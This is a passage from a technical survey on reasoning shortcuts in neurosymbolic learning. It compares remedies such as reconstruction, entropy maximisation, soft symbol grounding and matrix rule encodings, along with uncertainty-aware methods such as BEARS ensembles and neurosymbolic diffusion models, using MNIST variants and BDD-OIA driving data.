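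Addition and multiplication also complement each other. Together, the sum and product of two numbers determine which two numbers they are, but not their order. In the tiny training set from the first section, with the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, the sums alone allow 60 readings of the four digits. Training on the products as well, 20 and 6, leaves four readings: the correct one and three in which the extractor swaps 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both pairs.

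One more pair of digits is enough to choose between the remaining readings. A 4 and a 3 have the sum 7 and the product 12. If the extractor swapped 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, it would read them as 5 and 2, which have the right sum but the wrong product. If it made only one of these swaps, both the sum and the product would be wrong. With the sum as the only label, the same extra pair would still leave six readings.

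By the same reasoning, joint training would remove all 35 shortcuts from MNIST-EvenOdd. The digit 4 appears with 6 and with 8. The labels for the first pair allow it to be read only as 4 or 6, and those for the second only as 4 or 8, so it must be 4. This determines the other even digits, and the odd digits can be worked out the same way, starting from 1. This argument counts only the solutions that fit the labels for a per-object extractor, so training could still get stuck, as it did when the 4s and 9s had concept labels. Developers also need a second set of labels that takes less work to produce than concept labels. Products are easy to calculate from known digits, but anyone who knows the digits could label them directly.

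### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer questions about an image in words, so developers could ask it for concept labels instead of paying annotators. This would save very little work for prototypes on MNIST, because a person can label ten digits in a minute. It could save a great deal for dense supervision, since annotating all 21 concepts in the 16,080 training frames of BDD-OIA takes about 338,000 judgements.

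The rules can catch some of the model's mistakes. If it reports neither a pedestrian nor a red light but the correct action is "stop", at least one of its answers must be wrong. But if it mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the frame passes the check because its answers still imply "stop". The rules therefore miss the kind of mistake that concept labels are supposed to prevent. Occasional errors of this kind might average out over many frames, but if the error is systematic, the extractor would learn a shortcut directly from labels that appear valid.

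Such labels would also be difficult to judge against existing annotations. In the two frames with crossing pedestrians, a model prompted to detect whether any pedestrians are present should output "yes" both times. One of these answers would count as an error under the dataset's annotations, although it is true and agrees with the traffic rule. A developer would therefore have to check a sample of the model's labels against the images themselves, especially for concepts that have the same effect under the rules.

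## What can be done without concept labels?

Without concept labels, developers can still discourage a model from merging concepts or from interpreting the same object differently in different scenes. If two interpretations both fit the task labels and keep the concepts distinct, developers generally can't make the model learn the intended one, because neither the images nor the task labels show which symbol belongs to which concept. Marconato and colleagues tested several such remedies in 2023 and concluded that the remedies have clear limits and that none works across all tasks.

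### Reading each object separately

For a pair of digits, an unrestricted extractor can map each of the 100 possible pairs to any of the 100, which gives 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible remappings. A per-object extractor maps each of the ten digits to a single digit regardless of context, which gives only 10¹⁰.

In the 2023 experiments described earlier, per-object extractors eliminated shortcuts on MNIST-Add and on the XOR of three bits. Part of the effect on XOR comes from using the same network for every bit. If each bit had its own network, the extractor could flip any two bits without changing the label, so three shortcuts would remain.

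Consistent misreadings survive, including all 35 shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd.

The remedy also needs an input that comes in separate pieces. Developers could split a dashcam frame with an object detector, but a detector that finds pedestrians already encodes the concept the model is supposed to learn, and it probably learned that concept from labelled pedestrians.

### Reconstructing the input

Reconstruction adds a decoder, a second network that has to redraw the image from the concepts. The decoder usually also receives style variables, such as the slant and thickness of the handwriting. If the extractor classifies both 4s and 6s as 5s, the decoder gets the same symbol for both and can't determine which digit to draw.

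Marconato and colleagues proved that perfect reconstruction leaves only remappings α that send different combinations in the training data to different outputs. On MNIST-EvenOdd with a per-object extractor, the only shortcut left is then the one that exchanges 4 with 9, 1 with 6, and so on. Reconstruction doesn't rule out this shortcut because the decoder learns what each symbol looks like from the extractor's output. If the extractor labels 4s as "9", the decoder learns to draw a 4 whenever it receives "9".

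The proof requires the model to separate content from style. Otherwise, the extractor could merge 4s and 6s and encode the difference in a style variable, and the decoder would still draw both correctly. A developer can limit the number of style variables, but with too few, reconstruction is poor even when the concepts are perfect.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) had already considered the limits of such remedies. Complex scenes are harder still. In a dashcam frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 tall covers about 0.13% of the image. Leaving out the pedestrian reduces the decoder's reconstruction accuracy very little, so the loss barely penalises an extractor that ignores pedestrians.

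*Towards Overcoming Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning via Efficient Generative Proxies* (Lymperopoulos and Liu, 2026) takes a generative approach that emphasises efficiency. Greater efficiency would make generative remedies more practical, but a generator that learns only from unlabelled images and the extractor's own symbols would still not rule out an extractor that consistently swaps digits.

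### Using every concept value

Entropy maximisation discourages mergers without a decoder. It rewards the extractor for using all the values of a concept about equally often. For a concept with m values, training can add the penalty

1 − H(p̄)/ln m,

where p̄ is the average of the predicted distributions over a batch of images and H is the entropy. The penalty is zero if the extractor uses every value equally often and 1 if it always gives the same answer.

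MNIST-EvenOdd shows what this can achieve. If the eight kinds of training pair are equally common, the correct reading has an entropy of 3.25 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32. The earlier reading that uses only 1, 3, 5 and 7 has 1.75 bits. Of the 36 readings that fit the labels, 34 use at most nine digits, so their entropy can't exceed log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The other two, the correct reading and the one-to-one shortcut, both have exactly 3.25 bits.

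In practice, the entropy term didn't always prevent mergers either. DeepProbLog still used only about four digits with it in the rsbench comparison. As the previous section showed, the term worked much better when combined with labels for every 4 and 9. This fits the calculation, since the labels exclude the one-to-one shortcut and the entropy term penalises the mergers.

The penalty works poorly for rare concepts because it pushes the extractor to predict all values equally often. A person blocks the road in about 0.7% of BDD-OIA frames, so a correct extractor would have an entropy of 0.06 bits for this concept, while one that predicted a person in half of the frames would have the maximum of 1 bit. A developer who knows the true frequencies could use them as the target instead, but estimating them usually requires some concept labels.

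### Smoothing the probabilities

Smoothing also raises entropy, but for each image separately. It penalises overconfident predictions by the extractor, which excludes shortcuts that give a wrong concept a probability of 1.

Smoothing may help early in training. As an earlier section showed, the training signal for "pedestrian" on a "stop" image is proportional to 1 − r, where r is the probability of a red light. If smoothing keeps r at or below 0.95, the signal stays at 5% or more of its full strength, so the network can't completely stop learning about pedestrians.

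But smoothing doesn't favour correct concepts. Suppose a frame shows only a pedestrian, and the extractor gives a red light a probability of 1 and a pedestrian 0.5. This is an even mixture of "red light only" and "red light and pedestrian". Both combinations are wrong, but both mean "stop", so the model still predicts the right label with certainty. The correct probabilities are 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for a red light. These are more certain, so smoothing penalises them more.

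Smoothing also does not remove swaps where no mixture is available. With XOR, an extractor that reads each bit correctly with a probability of 0.9 is as smooth as one that flips each bit with a probability of 0.9, and both give the correct label a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

### Grouping images by appearance

Contrastive learning trains the network to recognise when two pictures come from the same original. A developer makes two distorted copies of each image, for example by shifting or blurring it, and training minimises

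−ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)].

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the network's representations of the two copies, the sum runs over this pair and pairs with other images in the batch, and τ controls how heavily the loss weights the most similar pairs. Training therefore moves the representations of copies of one image together and those of different images apart.

A contrastive loss makes it harder for a model to read two similar 4s as different digits, or to merge digits that look different. But the loss contains no concept names, so it is the same whether a group of 4s is named "4" or "9". It also pushes different images of a 4 apart, because it treats every other image in the batch as different.

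The choice of distortions matters too. Rotating images by 180 degrees would teach the network that a 6 and a 9 are the same digit. In driving scenes, random cropping could remove a pedestrian from one copy, so the network would learn to ignore pedestrians.

Even a perfect grouping does not by itself establish which concept each group represents. In SATNet, the logical part still had to learn this after Topan and colleagues added a grouping stage. If the network gives every concept its own group, only one-to-one assignments of concepts to groups remain possible, and the developer can check these for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* found one-to-one shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd and a reduced version of Kand-Logic, but none on MNIST-Half. Reconstruction, entropy maximisation and contrastive learning could therefore in principle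 be enough on MNIST-Half, but not on the other two.

### Choosing the distance in abductive learning

In abductive learning, the distance function determines which explanation of a label becomes the training target, so a developer can use it to favour plausible explanations. *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang et al., 2024) argues that a suitable distance function can reduce the harm from shortcuts.

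A distance that only compares combinations of concepts can't correct a shortcut once the network has learned it, because the network's prediction already explains the label and the program returns that prediction unchanged. The choice of distance can affect only the earlier steps, when predictions still contradict the labels.

A distance that also uses the image can correct more of the network's errors. For example, adding "red light" might increase the distance less when the frame contains a bright red spot high above the road. The program could then reject "red light" when the frame shows a pedestrian in daylight, even if the network rated it more likely. However, the developer then has to describe what a red light looks like, which is the information that the labels lack. The description can also be wrong, since the brake lights of a tall lorry would fit it.

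### Soft symbol grounding

Hard abductive learning commits to one explanation from the start, when the network's predictions are still close to random. Soft symbol grounding, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, delays that commitment. It samples combinations of concepts that fit the label, with a probability proportional to

p(c | x)^(1/γ),

where p(c | x) is the network's current probability for the combination and γ is a temperature that falls during training.

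In the "stop" image from the section on abductive learning, the network gives a red light a probability of 0.4 and a pedestrian 0.3. The table shows how often the method would sample each explanation for this image.

| Temperature γ | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

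At γ = 1, these weights reproduce the semantic loss. When γ is near zero, the method almost always selects the most probable explanation, as in hard abductive learning.

Large tasks have too many combinations to list, so the method takes a random walk among those that fit the label. Changing one concept at a time often fails, because a single changed digit breaks the sum. Each step sets some concepts aside, changes the others, and looks for values of those set aside that restore the label. The walk accepts or rejects the result by the same Metropolis rule as Soft-PNet, so moves to less probable combinations become rarer as the temperature falls.

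*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* identifies two weaknesses. The method keeps only one candidate for each example, so it may not recover from a bad start, and only the network's own predictions guide the walk.

Suppose two digits add up to 10. An untrained network gives each of the nine possible readings a probability of about 0.01, so the walk moves among them almost at random. The network then trains on whichever reading the walk happens to be on. If this raises that reading's probability to 0.05, the walk accepts one in five proposed moves to another reading at γ = 1 and one in 25 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.1 it accepts about one in ten million, so the arbitrary early choice is effectively permanent.

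Other training examples can correct the choice if they contradict it, but a shortcut is consistent with all of them. Lowering the temperature more slowly could therefore help the network escape a poor local optimum, but the correct reading has no advantage over a shortcut at any temperature. Keeping more candidates makes the training signal less noisy but has the same limitation, because the network still scores the candidates.

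This method is the "search without prototypes" from the previous section, which read only 27% of digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd and 32% on Visual Sudoku. Ordinary gradient training is just as arbitrary. According to *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, the best solutions of a model that treats concepts as independent form separate flat regions, and the random starting point determines which region the model reaches.

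### Rules as a matrix

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, propose that the way a model encodes its rules can also reduce shortcuts. They write a logic program as a matrix Q with one row per rule and one column for each basic statement and each negation. A basic statement might be "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". Every such statement has its own entry, which they call one-to-one grounding. Unlike the one-to-one readings above, this grounding links network outputs to statements and does not determine which digit the network's "2" output represents.

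If w lists the truth values of the statements and their negations, the model calculates

h = min(1, D(1 − min(1, Q(1 − w)))).

The inner part measures how far the conditions of each rule hold, and the matrix D passes the result to the statement that the rule implies. Constraints imply a special statement z, meaning "violation", and training pushes z towards 0. The calculation treats "and" as Łukasiewicz logic does. Takemura and Inoue compared several operators on ordinary MNIST-Add, where the matrix version classified 88.5% of digits correctly, compared with 91.7% for product logic and 82.9% for Gödel logic.

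#### A rule the model can satisfy by avoidance

In Takemura and Inoue's first experiment, the network has labels for every digit except 6. For the 6s it has only the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. A model can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s, by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. Takemura and Inoue also ran the reverse task, with 9 as the unlabelled digit. Because the other nine digits have labels, the experiments show how well a rule can replace the labels for one digit, not whether a model can learn without any labels.

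| Model | Accuracy, all digits | Upside-down 6s not read as 9 | 6s read correctly | 9s read correctly (reverse task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Network | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Variational learning | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
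| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
| Matrix encoding | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% | 65.6% |

Most models took reasoning shortcuts. The matrix encoding learned the missing digit fairly well, but DeepStochLog did better on both tasks. On USPS, another handwritten-digit dataset, the matrix encoding had the highest overall accuracy at 71.5%, but it classified only 42.4% of the 6s correctly, compared with 56.6% for DeepStochLog.

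Takemura and Inoue explain the result by arguing that their encoding forces nearly definite truth values, so a model can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. But a model could also use completely definite truth values to classify an upside-down 6 as not a 9. Their model avoided that classification 77.7% of the time.

The choice of operator is another possible explanation. Let a be the truth value of "the upside-down image is a 9" and b that of "the original is a 6". The matrix formula gives a violation of a − b whenever a exceeds b, so lowering a and raising b reduce it equally. In product logic, the violation is a(1 − b), so the gradient with respect to b is proportional to a and becomes small once the model has learned to avoid predicting 9.

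#### Adding sums to MNIST-Half

The second experiment trains models on MNIST-Half with the original four sums and then with extra sums. Every figure is digit accuracy averaged over ten runs, each with 10,000 training examples and five training passes. NeurASP appears twice, once with the possible digit pairs written out and once with an ordinary addition formula.

| Model | Original sums | + (0 + 2) | + (0 + 2, 0 + 3) | + (0 + 2, 0 + 4) | + all three |
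|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 21.1% | 26.2% | 35.4% | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Logic Tensor Network | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 27.1% |
| NeurASP, pairs written out | 41.1% | 97.4% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, addition formula | 41.0% | 41.1% | 91.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
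| Matrix encoding | 41.1% | 68.3% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 99.5% |

The sums in the original task determine the digits 0 and 1, which make up about 41% of the test images. A model that scores 41.1% has therefore probably learned these two digits and misread the other three, as happens under both MNIST-Half shortcuts. So the matrix encoding did not avoid the shortcuts on the original task.

Adding the sum 0 + 2 removes both shortcuts, because 0 is already known, so the sum gives 2, which determines 3 and 4. With no shortcuts left, the later columns test only whether training finds the one remaining solution. The matrix version found it reliably only with all three extra sums.

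The lowest scores don't show shortcuts either. Any per-object model that fitted the original labels would read 0 and 1 correctly and score at least 41%. DeepProbLog's 0.2% means it never learned the task, and 19.1% is what a model would score by reading every image as a 0. A fault in the set-up or too little training seems a more likely explanation than Takemura and Inoue's conclusion that such models struggle to escape their initial shortcuts.

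The printed rule for a sum of 5 accepts only a 2 followed by a 3. When the label is 5, the violation is 1 minus the truth value of "2 followed by 3", so the loss is −ln of that truth value, the same as if someone had labelled the pair "2, 3". A model that satisfied all the printed rules would have no shortcuts on the original task, yet the matrix version still scored 41.1%. Perhaps the program in the experiment accepted more pairs, or training failed. The gap between the two NeurASP versions is also puzzling. They scored 97.4% and 41.1% with one extra sum, but the same exact method should learn about equally well from equivalent rules.

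In a third experiment, the label is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by k. All the models did poorly for k from 2 to 5, as expected from the ambiguity of the labels. If all digit pairs occur, a per-object extractor has 1,023 shortcuts at k = 5 but only one at k = 10. For moderate k, DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and NeurASP did best, with the matrix encoding slightly behind. Takemura and Inoue note that all their tests use digits and rules without variables, so it is unknown whether the method would help with real scenes.

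### Proofs, experiments and conflicts

The table sets out the support for each remedy and the main kind of shortcut it leaves.

| Remedy | What survives | Support | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-object extractor | consistent misreadings | proof and experiments | XOR, MNIST-Add; fails on MNIST-EvenOdd |
| Reconstruction | one-to-one exchanges | proof, if the decoder is perfect | shortcut counts for MNIST-EvenOdd and the driving rule |
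| Entropy maximisation | one-to-one exchanges | experiments | MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic |
| Smoothing | even mixtures, uncertain swaps | worked examples | driving rule, XOR |
| Contrastive learning | one-to-one exchanges | worked examples | digits, driving scenes |
| Abduction with a chosen distance | any shortcut already learned, unless the distance uses the image | theoretical analysis | driving rule as an example |
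| Soft symbol grounding | any shortcut | experiments | MNIST-EvenOdd, Visual Sudoku |
| Matrix encoding | both MNIST-Half shortcuts | experiments | MNIST-Half, missing digits, remainders |

Because the remedies exclude different shortcuts, a developer might want to combine them. Per-object extractors and reconstruction work well together, since the decoder can then redraw each digit from its own symbol. Smoothing and reconstruction work against each other. The amount of information that the concepts carry about the image is

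H(p̄) − average of H(p(c | x)).

Reconstruction needs this difference to be large. Entropy maximisation increases it by raising the first term, but smoothing reduces it by raising the second. If ten digits are equally common and the extractor is completely certain, the concepts carry 3.32 bits. If smoothing limits the probability of the chosen digit to 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, they carry only 2.54 bits, and a decoder that samples a digit from these probabilities gets the wrong symbol one time in ten. Smoothing also conflicts with the late stages of soft symbol grounding, when the falling temperature pushes the extractor towards certainty.

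Two remedies can also favor the same wrong concept. In the simplified driving task, the rule never uses the green light, so it doesn't constrain what that symbol means. If half the frames were taken at night, an extractor could use "green light" to mean "daytime". The symbol would then have maximum entropy, and it would help the decoder far more than a real green light, which covers only a few pixels.

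## Can a model tell which of its concepts are unreliable?

A model can show which of its concepts are unreliable if it assigns probability to several interpretations of an image instead of just one. Standard models rarely do this, and most treat concepts as independent, which usually prevents them from representing the uncertainty that shortcuts create. They end up highly confident in wrong concepts. Ensembles and diffusion models can represent that uncertainty, but they don't necessarily make the concepts correct.

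### Keeping several readings open

When Marconato and colleagues proposed the BEARS method in 2024, they set three requirements for a shortcut-aware model. It should be unsure only about the concepts that shortcuts affect, still predict labels well, and not need expensive concept labels.

A model can meet these requirements by mixing several remappings that all fit the training labels:

p(c | g) = Σ ωᵢ · 1[c = αᵢ(g)].

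Here g is the true combination of concepts, each αᵢ is a remapping that fits, and the weights ωᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the mixture gives equal weight to the correct driving extractor and the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. On a frame with only a pedestrian, it assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "pedestrian only" and "red light only". On a clear road, both extractors output "nothing", so the mixture assigns "nothing" a probability of 1.

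Mixing doesn't reduce label accuracy, because every reading in the mixture implies the correct label. This holds only if the mixture averages complete combinations of concepts, not each concept separately.

The mixture is useful when the rules change. In an emergency, the ambulance from the first section may pass a red light but must still stop for a lone pedestrian. If it met one, the swapped extractor would give "go" a probability of 1, whereas the mixture would give "stop" and "go" 0.5 each. The vehicle could respond to that uncertainty by braking or handing over to a driver.

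Marconato and colleagues proved that if each image determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines its label, every mixture of the fitting remappings has zero entropy for the combinations on which they all agree. A mixture can therefore be uncertain only where the remappings disagree. If they give m different outputs for a combination, some mixture reaches the maximum entropy for it, ln m. But different combinations may need different weights on the remappings, so one mixture may not reach the maximum for all of them.

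### Confidence in wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-Half to find out whether standard models already behave this way. All three predicted at least 90% of the labels correctly but only about 43% of the digits. Their calibration errors were between 0.69 and 0.71 for the concepts and at most 0.02 for the labels. A user who looked only at a model's confidence in its labels would not have known that it was misidentifying the digits.

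On new pairs of digits, the concept error rose to 0.87 or 0.88, and the label error rose to at least 0.92 because the models confidently predicted wrong sums. On the real dashcam frames of BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog again predicted the actions from poor concepts, and its concept calibration error was 0.84.

The exact values should be read with some caution. A model with 43% accuracy that was completely confident in every digit would have a calibration error of 0.57, so values near 0.70 suggest that the calculation differed from the standard one. Comparisons between models in the same study should be more reliable.

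### Why independent concepts rule out this doubt

The XOR task shows the problem in its simplest form. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a per-object extractor on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, labelled only with the XOR of the two digits. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but in 11 of them the extractor read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

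A shortcut-aware model that receives images of a 1 and a 0 should give (1,0) and (0,1) a probability of 0.5 each, because nothing in the data favours either reading. Each digit is then equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. But a model that treats the concepts as independent has to multiply the probabilities of the individual digits, which gives all four combinations 0.25.

| Reading | XOR | Shortcut-aware model | Independent concepts, 0.5 each |
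|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of the probability now falls on the wrong label. The independent model cannot both represent the correct uncertainty about its concepts and predict the correct label, and training rewards predicting the correct label.

Van Krieken and colleagues generalise this by defining a confusion set for each true combination of concept values, which contains every output that the mixed remappings give for that combination. A model with independent concepts can represent the mixture only if, in every confusion set, some concepts have fixed values, the others take every possible combination of values, and all the resulting combinations have the correct label. This is because the model multiplies the probabilities of its concepts, so if two concepts are both uncertain, all four combinations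 of their values have a probability above zero.

The theorem assumes that concepts are yes-or-no, that each image determines its concepts, and that the rules give each combination of concepts one label. It also assumes that the extractor can learn any function of the image, so a larger network would not help.

In the driving task, an independent model that is certain of a red light can be unsure whether there is also a pedestrian, because the car stops either way. But it can't be certain that at least one of the two hazards is present while being unsure which.

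A stricter theorem covers models that can represent the mixture with any weights. A model that treats concepts as independent can do this exactly when each confusion set contains one combination, or two that differ in a single concept. For example, a rule that returns the first of two bits and ignores the second meets this condition. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules meaningless in practice. That seems too strong, because the simplified driving rule ignores the green light in the same way.

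DeepProbLog can also avoid the limitation if a programmer adds a random fact, such as one that selects between two readings. The standard benchmark programs contain no such facts.

### The debate over richer models

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) began the criticism of independence in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They proved that the usual losses push independent models towards overconfidence, and that the best solutions usually form disconnected regions, which makes training harder.

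Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) questioned whether this analysis reflected typical tasks. According to the reply by van Krieken and colleagues, they showed that a richer model could learn worse concepts than an independent one. Their example was Traffic Lights MNIST, where the label is 0 if both images show a 1, and 1 otherwise. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that this task has no shortcuts for a per-object extractor. The network can learn what a 1 looks like from pairs labelled 0, and then learn the 0s from mixed pairs. An independent model does well because the task leaves no uncertainty about the concepts.

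Van Krieken and colleagues then compared three models on both tasks. One treated the digits as independent, and a joint model had a separate output for each of the four pairs. An autoregressive model predicted the digits in sequence, so the second prediction could depend on the first. They trained each model with the semantic loss and with a loss that asks for equal probability on all N combinations that fit the label:

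−(1/N) Σ ln p(c | x), summed over those combinations.

| Model | Loss | Traffic Lights: concept accuracy | Traffic Lights: calibration error | XOR: label accuracy | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | semantic | 99.9% | 0.00 | 99.8% | 0.55 |
| Independent | uniform | 46.3% | 0.30 | 51.5% | 0.29 |
| Joint | semantic | 69.3% | 0.30 | 99.7% | 0.45 |
| Joint | uniform | 75.7% | 0.01 | 99.7% | 0.07 |
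| Autoregressive | semantic | 99.9% | 0.00 | 99.9% | 0.55 |
| Autoregressive | uniform | 88.8% | 0.15 | 99.9% | 0.10 |

With the semantic loss, the richer models were still overconfident on XOR. They could represent uncertainty, but the loss did not reward it. The uniform loss corrected this, but it reduced the autoregressive model's concept accuracy on Traffic Lights from 99.9% to 88.8%, probably because it trains the model to spread probability over every concept combination the rule allows for a label, including those that other training examples rule out.

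The experiment therefore partly supports both positions. The independence assumption prevents awareness on XOR, but replacing it isn't enough, and the wrong replacement can make good concepts worse.

### BEARS: an ensemble that disagrees

BEARS, short for "BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts", builds the mixture from several complete models. Each member may treat its concepts as independent, because averaging the members creates the missing dependence. Marconato and colleagues train the members one after another. Member t maximises

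ln p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ p̄(c | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(c | x)),

where p̄ is the average concept distribution of the members so far, including the new one. The first term rewards correct labels. The KL term rewards concepts that differ from the average, and the entropy term rewards uncertainty within the new member. The developer chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂.

Suppose the first member assigns probability 1 to "red light" for an image of a lone pedestrian. If the second member does the same, its KL term is 0. If the second member instead assigns probability 1 to "pedestrian", the average gives each concept 0.5 and the term is ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a second member on one image. On a clear road, a member that disagreed completely would predict "stop", and its label loss would be unbounded. Unless γ₁ is very large, disagreement therefore improves the objective only where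 it is consistent with the labels.

Marconato and colleagues compared BEARS with four general methods for reducing overconfidence. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons, and the Laplace approximation uses networks close to the trained one. A probabilistic bottleneck model outputs a normal distribution for each concept, and a deep ensemble averages several networks without using the rules to make them differ. The table gives concept calibration errors, with the best of these four methods in each row.

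| Task | Architecture | Standard model | Best other method | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| | Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| | Logic Tensor Network | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| MNIST-Half, new pairs | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| | Semantic loss | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| | Logic Tensor Network | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| BDD-OIA, all concepts | DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
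| BDD-OIA, forward and stop | DeepProbLog | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| BDD-OIA, right turn | DeepProbLog | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| BDD-OIA, left turn | DeepProbLog | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

BEARS had the lowest error in every row. Dropout and the Laplace approximation probably helped less because they use variations of one trained network, which tend to interpret the concepts the same way it does.

On MNIST-Half, BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0. Marconato and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each output value across all images. The output "1" is uncertain because one of the two shortcuts labels images of a 3 as 1, even though the training sums determine how the extractor must label images of a 1.

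This ensemble takes longer to train. One batch took 0.073 seconds for the last of its five members, compared with 0.011 for ordinary DeepProbLog and 0.017 for a member of a deep ensemble. If the time rises evenly from the first member to the fifth, training the whole ensemble takes about 19 times as long as training one model. Marconato and colleagues used five members on the synthetic tasks and 20 on BDD-OIA.

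### Diffusion models: revealing concepts in steps

Diffusion models are best known as image generators that start from noise and remove it gradually. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, adapt a version for discrete data, which starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps. For the XOR images of a 1 and a 0, an ideal model would proceed as follows:

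1. With both digits hidden, the network gives each digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 0.
2. The program picks one digit to reveal, say the first, and draws its value from these probabilities. Suppose it draws a 0.
3. The network processes the images again, together with the revealed 0. It has learned that these two digits differ, so it now gives the second digit a probability of 1 of being a 1.

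Over many repetitions, half the samples are (0,1) and half are (1,0). The network treats the hidden digits as independent at each step, but later predictions depend on the values already revealed. To predict a label, the program draws several samples, applies the rules to each and returns the most common result.

Training normally requires the true concepts, which are missing here. The model therefore samples a combination c⁰ that fits the label, or comes as close as possible, and uses it as a temporary target. It hides each concept with probability t, where t is a random number between 0 and 1, to get a partly hidden combination cᵗ. The loss, averaged over these random choices, is

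(1/t) Σ −ln p(cᵢ⁰ | cᵗ, x) + Σ −ln p(yⱼ | cᵗ, x) − H(q).

The first sum runs over the hidden concepts and trains the network to restore them. The second runs over the parts of the label, such as the digits of a sum, and trains the network to predict concepts that give the correct output. H(q) is the entropy of the distribution q from which the model samples its targets. Maximising it encourages the model to spread probability across all combinations of concepts that fit the label.

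The method reuses existing inference for the second sum. Each p(yⱼ | cᵗ, x) is the same kind of sum that DeepProbLog calculates, except that the network also receives the revealed concepts. Because the remaining concepts are independent within a step, the circuits described earlier still work. For tasks too large for a circuit, the program samples combinations and estimates the gradient from how often they get each part of the label right. This requires a label with separate parts, so that a partly correct sample still provides a training signal.

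Van Krieken and colleagues could only approximate the entropy term, by predicting all the concepts in a single step. A conditional version measures the entropy only over concept combinations that fit the label, which requires a circuit, while an unconditional version uses all combinations. They also found that the relative weights of the three terms were critical to performance.

The sampling approach scales well. Maps of 30 by 30 squares with five possible traversal weights per square have 5⁹⁰⁰ combinations of concepts. On these maps, the diffusion model found a shortest path in 97.4% of cases, compared with 93.7% for the best competing method.

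### Comparing the two methods

The next table uses results from *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*. BEARS uses DeepProbLog here. "New pairs" are digit combinations that did not occur in training. The BDD-OIA scores are F1 scores, and the others are accuracies.

| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Concept calibration error | Labels, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 0.69 | 5.8% |
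| | BEARS | 99.2% | 43.3% | 0.37 | 6.3% |
| | Diffusion, unconditional | 99.1% | 79.4% | 0.38 | 10.9% |
| | Diffusion, conditional | 99.1% | 71.2% | 0.05 | 28.3% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 70.8% | 0.4% | 0.81 | 7.3% |
| | BEARS | 92.0% | 0.5% | 0.29 | 1.6% |
| | Diffusion, unconditional | 97.5% | 0.4% | 0.21 | 0.0% |
| | Diffusion, conditional | 98.3% | 20.3% | 0.03 | 0.0% |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.39 | – |
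| | BEARS | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.16 | – |
| | Diffusion, unconditional | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | – |

The conditional diffusion model had by far the best calibration on both digit tasks. On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, BEARS was slightly better calibrated, and the diffusion model predicted labels slightly better. The calibration errors on BDD-OIA are much lower than those in the original BEARS study, so the two papers probably calculated them differently.

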